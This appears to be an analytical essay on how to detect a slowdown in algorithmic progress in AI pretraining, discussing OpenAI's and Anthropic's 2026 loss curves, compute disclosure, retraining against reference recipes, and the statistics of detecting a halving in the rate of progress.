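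If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the test code, a model that still scored 0.91 per token would predict the whole text 5% better, equivalent to 0.865 on the old scale. That improvement would take about 3.5 times as much effective compute, assuming an exponent of 0.093 and a floor of 0.5, and none of it would appear on the chart. The 5% is invented for illustration, but an uncorrected switch of tokenizer could make the plateau look flatter than it was. It would not produce the fall in 2026, nearly two years later, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again, to one that needed more tokens.

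Ord also criticizes the use of code as the test. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so they would predict code better even if they had improved at nothing else. Patel and Han likewise refused to compare their small models by loss on a fixed dataset, because the models had trained on different data. Raschka lists the amount of code in the training mix among the unglamorous choices that produce pretraining gains.

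Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides a partial check. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, correcting for differences between tokenizers and using only text from after the models' training cutoffs. The losses on three mixtures of text (code, web pages and miscellaneous material) correlated strongly, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used.

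This suggests that a code test ranks recent models much as other tests would. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's curve, because Ivanov's models cover only 18 months, all after developers had begun to emphasise code. A shift in emphasis between 2022 and 2026 could still have affected OpenAI's scores. But only a sudden shift would explain the break, and nothing published so far points to one in OpenAI's training mix in early 2026.

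### The missing figures

Every account above depends on how much compute went into each model, which OpenAI did not publish with its losses. Raschka welcomed the record as evidence that pretraining had not plateaued, but said he would love to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

Models with matching losses show how much the estimate depends on training compute. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had about the same loss and came out roughly 14 months apart. If GPT-5.5 took a quarter of GPT-4.5's compute, OpenAI's efficiency rose fourfold in that time, or about 3.3× a year. If it took half, the rate was about 1.8× a year, and if it took the same compute, efficiency did not rise at all. These rates cover nearly the whole range from a complete halt to the historical pace, and more careful loss measurements can't narrow it.

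Knowing how much compute went into the models on either side of February 2026 would largely settle what caused the break. If compute rose as much as the effective compute implied by the loss, the cause would be a change in spending. If it rose much less, algorithms or data improved. Even then, an outsider could not tell new discoveries from old ones that OpenAI had held back, because a model's release date doesn't show when its researchers found the methods in it.

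### Anthropic's loss curve

Twelve days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic published its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder, presents it as a response to that post.

Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less distinct than OpenAI's, according to an update to METR's analysis reported by Techkoll. METR suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies tested on different data, so their loss levels aren't comparable, and a fall of 0.1 may not mean the same thing for both. The shapes of the curves are still informative, because Anthropic's should have flattened too if the industry had run out of ways to improve pretraining between 2023 and 2025. The plateau was probably specific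 to OpenAI, much as the two companies' capability trends changed pace at different times.

Kaplan also states that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. He adds that public estimates of these models' training compute have typically been too high.

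Kaplan's statement is the most direct from inside a leading company, but it concerns the shares of progress that come from algorithms and compute. As with the shares Ho and colleagues calculated, algorithms can account for most of the progress because they are improving quickly or because compute is growing slowly. The figure of 10^26 FLOP suggests that slow growth in compute is at least part of the reason. Ho and colleagues put a leading model of early 2024 at 10^25 FLOP, and fivefold growth each year would have taken the leading models to 2.5 × 10^26 by early 2026. Kaplan's statement is therefore good evidence that algorithms were still producing large gains, but poor evidence on whether those gains were coming faster or slower than before.

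His remark about public estimates matters more for detecting a slowdown, because overestimates of compute that grow from year to year make algorithmic progress appear to slow. If outsiders got last year's compute right but overestimated the newest model's threefold, a true pace of 3× a year would look like no progress. It is unclear from Kaplan's statement whether the overestimates have been growing.

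### Why capability scores did not bend

If OpenAI's base models suddenly began to improve much faster, its finished models should have done so too. Yet neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's own capability index has a trend break in early 2026. The opposite happened earlier, around the arrival of reasoning models, when Epoch AI's capability measures sped up while OpenAI's loss was flat. As Lorica notes, GPT-4o and o3 score 127 and 149 on the ECI despite their similar losses. By the rough conversion applied earlier to DeepSeek's models, that 22-point gain is equivalent to at least a hundredfold increase in training compute. Kaplan says more generally that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the index and almost no change in loss.

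On 5 December 2026, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for instance to work through a problem before answering. Improving the second skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so both skills raise a model's score, and the balance between them has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

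The hypothesis easily explains the years before 2026, when reasoning training raised scores without changing loss, but it needs a further assumption for 2026. If next-token prediction began to improve much faster while total capability kept its old pace, gains from the use of output tokens must have shrunk at about the same time. That could have happened if the easy returns from reasoning training were running out, or if OpenAI moved effort back to pretraining. A steady capability index would then have hidden the decline in those gains, because faster progress in next-token prediction offset it.

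METR labels the note as unfinished work that has had less review than METR's reports. Its premise, that the capability trend should have changed slope, is also uncertain. Less than a year of data follows the break, and the error margin on each ECI score is several points wide, so a modest change in slope could easily go unnoticed. And if much of the fall in loss came from better prediction of code alone, a broad index should rise less than the fall in loss suggests.

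In Ivanov's regression, the ECI scores of open-weight models rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed base-model loss (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress came from something that base-model loss does not measure. Ivanov is unsure whether this figure applies to the leading closed models. If it does, capability would keep rising at about half its former speed even if pretraining progress stopped completely, and an analyst who tracked only capability would see a much milder slowdown than the one in pretraining.

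### What an observer could have concluded in late 2025

Nobody outside OpenAI had the loss figures in 2025, but some people suspected a plateau. One commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* noted that METR's time horizon for base models had risen only from 5 minutes for GPT-4 to 9 minutes for GPT-4o, 14 months later. That is a doubling time of about 16 months, compared with seven months for METR's overall trend. According to the same discussion, GPT-4.5 had a horizon of 30 to 40 minutes, so a larger base model still performed much better. Another participant expected training compute to keep growing into 2026, when the first data centres of about a gigawatt for a single AI company were due, with the effects visible in models through 2027.

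In the full loss record up to GPT-5.2, loss fell by 0.08 in a few months and then, apart from GPT-4.5, showed almost no change for nearly three years. An observer with that record could have correctly concluded that the effective compute behind OpenAI's standard base models had hardly grown. A careful observer would also have noticed that GPT-4.5 did better than the models that followed it, and inferred that OpenAI was choosing to train cheaper base models.

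The observer would have gone beyond the evidence by concluding that OpenAI's algorithms had stopped improving, because they had no compute figures to test this. gw's account implies that the conclusion would also have been wrong. The record could also have led to a bad forecast. Extending it at METR's early slope of 0.022 a year would have predicted a loss of 0.76 in late 2032, but OpenAI reached that loss in 2026.

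## What measurements would show a slowdown sooner?

OpenAI's plateau was hard to interpret because the company published its losses without the training compute. Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling the compute, and companies can avoid it by disclosing the compute they used. Analysts can remove another source of doubt by deciding in advance what would count as a slowdown. But if progress depends on rare, large innovations, the timing of those innovations could delay detection far longer than measurement error would.

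### Retraining against a stated reference

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to train models with an old recipe and a new one on the same text, at several sizes, and compare the compute they need to reach the same loss. The experimenter can count the operations instead of guessing how much compute a company used. Using several sizes shows how the gain changes with scale, and naming the reference algorithm lets other researchers repeat the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues did this for transformers and LSTMs, but they compared a few designs once, and detecting a slowdown requires a series of comparisons over time.

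Patel and Han came closer to a yearly series, and someone could extend their work by adding a new recipe and dataset every year at the same training budgets. They measured progress with benchmark scores, which are noisier than losses, and repeated runs with different random seeds to reduce the noise. A yearly series could instead compare methods by their loss, training every recipe on one fixed dataset, and use benchmarks only to compare datasets.

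The loss measurements would have to be precise. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues found for modern transformers, 20% more compute lowers the reducible loss by only about 1.7%. At a loss of 4.4 in their experiments, the drop is about 0.04. At GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code, assuming a floor of 0.5, the drop is 0.007, close to the rounding error in a figure with two decimals.

Retraining also has two limitations. Affordable runs are small, and their gains may not carry over to large models. Outsiders can retrain models using only the methods that companies publish. If the leading companies kept more of their methods secret, a series built on public methods would flatten even if their internal research continued at the same pace.

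### A fixed reference or a moving one

Algorithmic progress measured against an LSTM can slow just because compute grows more slowly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this matters little for companies' own figures, because companies probably measure progress every few months and compute grows little in that time. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design gives a gain of 1.1× at 10^20 FLOP and 4× at 10^25 FLOP. If the gain rises smoothly between those points and compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the gain grows by only about 4% in three months.

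Errors accumulate when researchers link many short comparisons into a chain. If each quarterly link has an independent error of 20%, the total after two years has a typical error of about 0.57 in log terms. A single fixed-reference comparison between recipes two years apart, with a 20% error in each measurement, has an error of about 0.28. Researchers could run both, and if the fixed-reference figure grew faster than the chained one by more than the errors could explain, the difference would indicate how much of the measured progress came from scaling.

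### Loss together with compute

Only the companies can measure progress at the frontier directly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, who dated the break in OpenAI's losses for METR, also discuss what additional data would help interpret it. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra hoped other companies would follow OpenAI's example, and argues that the figures need not be comparable between companies at first. Comparability isn't needed to detect a slowdown, because a consistent series from one company is enough.

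The most useful addition would be the pretraining compute of each base model, given as a specific figure rather than an upper bound. Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP is consistent with a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and with one of 9 × 10^25. Those differ by a factor of 4.5, equivalent to about a year and a half of progress at 2.7× a year.

Compute figures alone would still mislead if companies changed the ratio of training tokens to parameters. Patel and Han report that companies train frontier models on up to 100 times more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends for their size, because smaller models are cheaper to run. A company that raised this ratio further would need more compute to reach the same loss, so its algorithms would appear to improve more slowly. Outsiders could correct for this if companies published the number of parameters and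 training tokens, or results from a few smaller runs of each recipe. Estimating the floor, coefficient and exponent of a recipe's loss curve takes at least three runs at different compute budgets.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI start-up Magic, reports loss together with compute. Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, then used ten times more compute to train a model that beat every public open base model at predicting text. A 50-fold gap between two companies equals almost four years of progress at 2.7× a year. An analyst who switched from one company's figures to another's partway through a series could create or hide a slowdown much larger than a halving.

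Disclosure may also change what companies do. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common loss limits and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss would then flatten because of the agreement, whether or not research had slowed. But if companies kept training new models down to the limit, the compute they needed would measure algorithmic efficiency at a fixed target, much as the AlexNet study did for images.

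A limit would also give companies a reason to distort the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would understate its ability. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries companies under a limit would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure.

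Companies also have commercial reasons to keep compute figures secret. In METR's review of AI research at Anthropic, the company removed evidence to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An evaluator with similar access could publish only the yearly efficiency gain, which would reveal less to competitors than the underlying figures. Even with access, researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained uncertain how to combine the redacted evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

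Even complete figures would not distinguish new discoveries from a backlog of earlier ones, like the one gw suspects at OpenAI. Publishing training start dates would let researchers correct for the delay between training and release, but not for the delay between discovery and training.

### A rule fixed before the data arrive

An analyst who can place a break anywhere can make an ordinary trend appear to have one. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that the extra parameter can always be used to fit the last data point exactly. One unusually good or bad model is then enough to produce an apparent new trend.

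In its 2026 search for an acceleration, Epoch AI guarded against this partly by deciding in advance to judge curves on their predictions over six months. It also tested whether the winning curve was stable by repeating the comparison with one observation, or a tenth of the daily data, left out each time. A rival curve counted as one of the best if it beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials. But reasoning models had been on sale for a year and a half by then, so the idea of an acceleration had already come from the data.

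A stronger design would set the rule before the models exist by naming the reference algorithm, the test text, the old rate of progress, the dates of the checks and the shortfall that would count as a slowdown. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Checking once a year for five years, with a 5% risk each time, gives a total risk of roughly 15%.

### How long a halving would take to show

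Suppose efficiency has been growing 2.7× a year (a log rate of 1.0) and growth slows to 1.6× a year (0.5). In log terms, the shortfall from the old trend then grows by 0.5 a year. This example assumes the analyst knows the old rate exactly.

If progress is smooth, only measurement error can hide the shortfall. With yearly measurements accurate to about 20%, the difference between two of them has a typical error of 0.28. An analyst looking only for a slowdown can report one when the shortfall exceeds 1.64 times this error. Under steady progress, this rule would falsely report a slowdown 5% of the time. The chance of detecting the halving is about 55% at the first yearly measurement and 97% at the second.

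If 10-fold jumps arrive at random every four years on average, as in the earlier model, total log growth over t years has a standard deviation of about 1.15 × √t, even with perfect measurements.

| Years since the halving | Expected shortfall | Shortfall ÷ typical error, smooth progress | Shortfall ÷ typical error, random jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
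| 10 | 5.0 | 18 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 27 | 1.7 |

With random jumps, the expected shortfall passes 1.64 standard deviations after (1.64 × 1.15 / 0.5)² years, or about 14. Under the two-sided standard of 1.96, it takes about 20 years. At either point, the chance of detecting the slowdown is only about even. Adding the 20% measurement error back lengthens the wait by about three weeks, so better measurement would barely help in this case because nearly all the noise comes from the random jumps.

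The old rate is also harder to estimate when progress comes in jumps. Twelve years of such history would still leave a typical error of about 0.33 a year, so the shortfall could never exceed about 1.5 standard errors, however long the analyst waited.

The wait depends on the size of the jumps. If the same average growth came from doublings instead of 10-fold jumps, the shortfall would stand out after about four years. With 1.5-fold jumps, it would stand out after about two and a half. Analysts could also shorten the wait by using retraining experiments to measure large innovations separately from small improvements. If the small improvements halved from 0.41 to about 0.2 a year, that part of the slowdown would probably show by the third yearly measurement. It would take much longer to tell whether large innovations had become rarer, because even at a steady average of one every four years,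 there is a 5% chance of a gap of at least 12 years.

The same rule can therefore work well when progress is smooth and badly when it comes in random jumps. Suppose the analyst reports a slowdown whenever efficiency is less than half of what the old trend predicts. If progress is smooth and measurements are accurate to 20%, this rule has a less than 4% chance of a false alarm over five yearly checks and an 86% chance of detecting the halving at the second check. If progress comes in random jumps and has not slowed, the rule gives a false alarm within two years about 60% of the time, because that is the chance that no jump arrives.

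### Updating on weak evidence

Forecasters can't wait 15 years, and they don't need to treat a test as a verdict. They can ask how much more probable the evidence is if progress has halved than if it has stayed steady, and adjust their belief by that ratio. If a study finds an apparent change of exactly a halving, and its errors are bell-shaped, the likelihood ratio is

exp(½ × (change ÷ standard error)²)

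Suppose the one published split test of language models had shown a fall of 0.5 in log growth. Its standard error was about 1.3 by the earlier approximation, so the likelihood ratio would be exp(½ × (0.5/1.3)²), or 1.08. A forecaster who had thought a slowdown 30% likely would then raise that probability to about 32%, because multiplying the prior odds of 0.43 by 1.08 gives 0.46.

This would barely change a forecast. Average log growth, weighted by the probability of each rate, falls from 0.85 to 0.84 a year, and the expected gain over four years drops from about 30-fold to 29-fold. The gap between the two scenarios matters more for planning. Four years at the old rate give a 55-fold gain, compared with 7-fold at the new rate.

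The next table applies the same formula to stronger evidence, always assuming that the analyst observes exactly the expected shortfall.

| Evidence of a halving | Likelihood ratio | A 30% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Split test of existing data | 1.08 | 32% |
| Split test with 50 times as much data | 40 | 95% |
| One year, smooth progress, 20% errors | 4.8 | 67% |
| Two years, smooth progress, 20% errors | about 500 | over 99% |
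| Two years, random jumps, perfect measurement | 1.2 | 34% |
| Fifteen years, random jumps, perfect measurement | 4.1 | 64% |

A forecaster who is unsure whether progress is smooth or depends on occasional large innovations should respond to a shortfall by an amount between what the two cases would justify. If they simply assumed smooth progress, a two-year shortfall could turn a modest suspicion of a slowdown into near certainty, even when the cause was an ordinary gap between large innovations.

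### Pooling the estimates

Combining studies might be an easy way to get stronger evidence. Five independent estimates of a change, each with a standard error of 1.3, would have a combined standard error of 0.58. If their average showed the rate of progress halving, a 30% belief in a slowdown would rise to 38%.

The existing studies are not independent because they share people, models, compute figures and assumptions about the returns to compute. If the errors of any two studies had a correlation of 0.5, averaging five studies would reduce the error only as much as averaging about 1.7 independent ones. The combined standard error would be 1.0, and the belief would rise to 33%. The 0.5 is invented, but the correlation is surely not zero. If differences between labs biased every study in the same direction, averaging would not remove that bias.

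Studies may also agree because of how researchers check their work. In the *Rosetta Stone* study, Epoch AI cited agreement with the 2024 language-model estimate as a reason for confidence in its own method. This check is sensible, but it makes the two results less useful as separate evidence, because researchers might be more likely to look for a mistake when their result clearly disagrees with an earlier one.

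Most of the studies estimate a single rate of progress, and only one has tested whether that rate changed. Averaging their rates therefore wouldn't show whether progress had slowed. Researchers would first have to estimate the change between an earlier and a later period within each study, so that errors common to both periods partly cancel, and then combine those changes. They should also repeat the calculation leaving out each input the studies share, such as the Llama 3.1 models, one at a time to see how much the result depends on it.

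Studies of the same years also share the same history of inventions, so pooling them cannot remove the error of about 0.67 that random jumps add to any comparison of the two halves of 2012 to 2023. Under the jump model, an apparent halving of the rate of progress would therefore raise a 30% belief in a slowdown to at most about 36%. Pooling future disclosures from several companies would work better, because one company's backlog or choice of a cheaper base model need not coincide with another's. Averaging would reduce that noise, but it would not remove the effect of a large innovation that spread through the whole industry.
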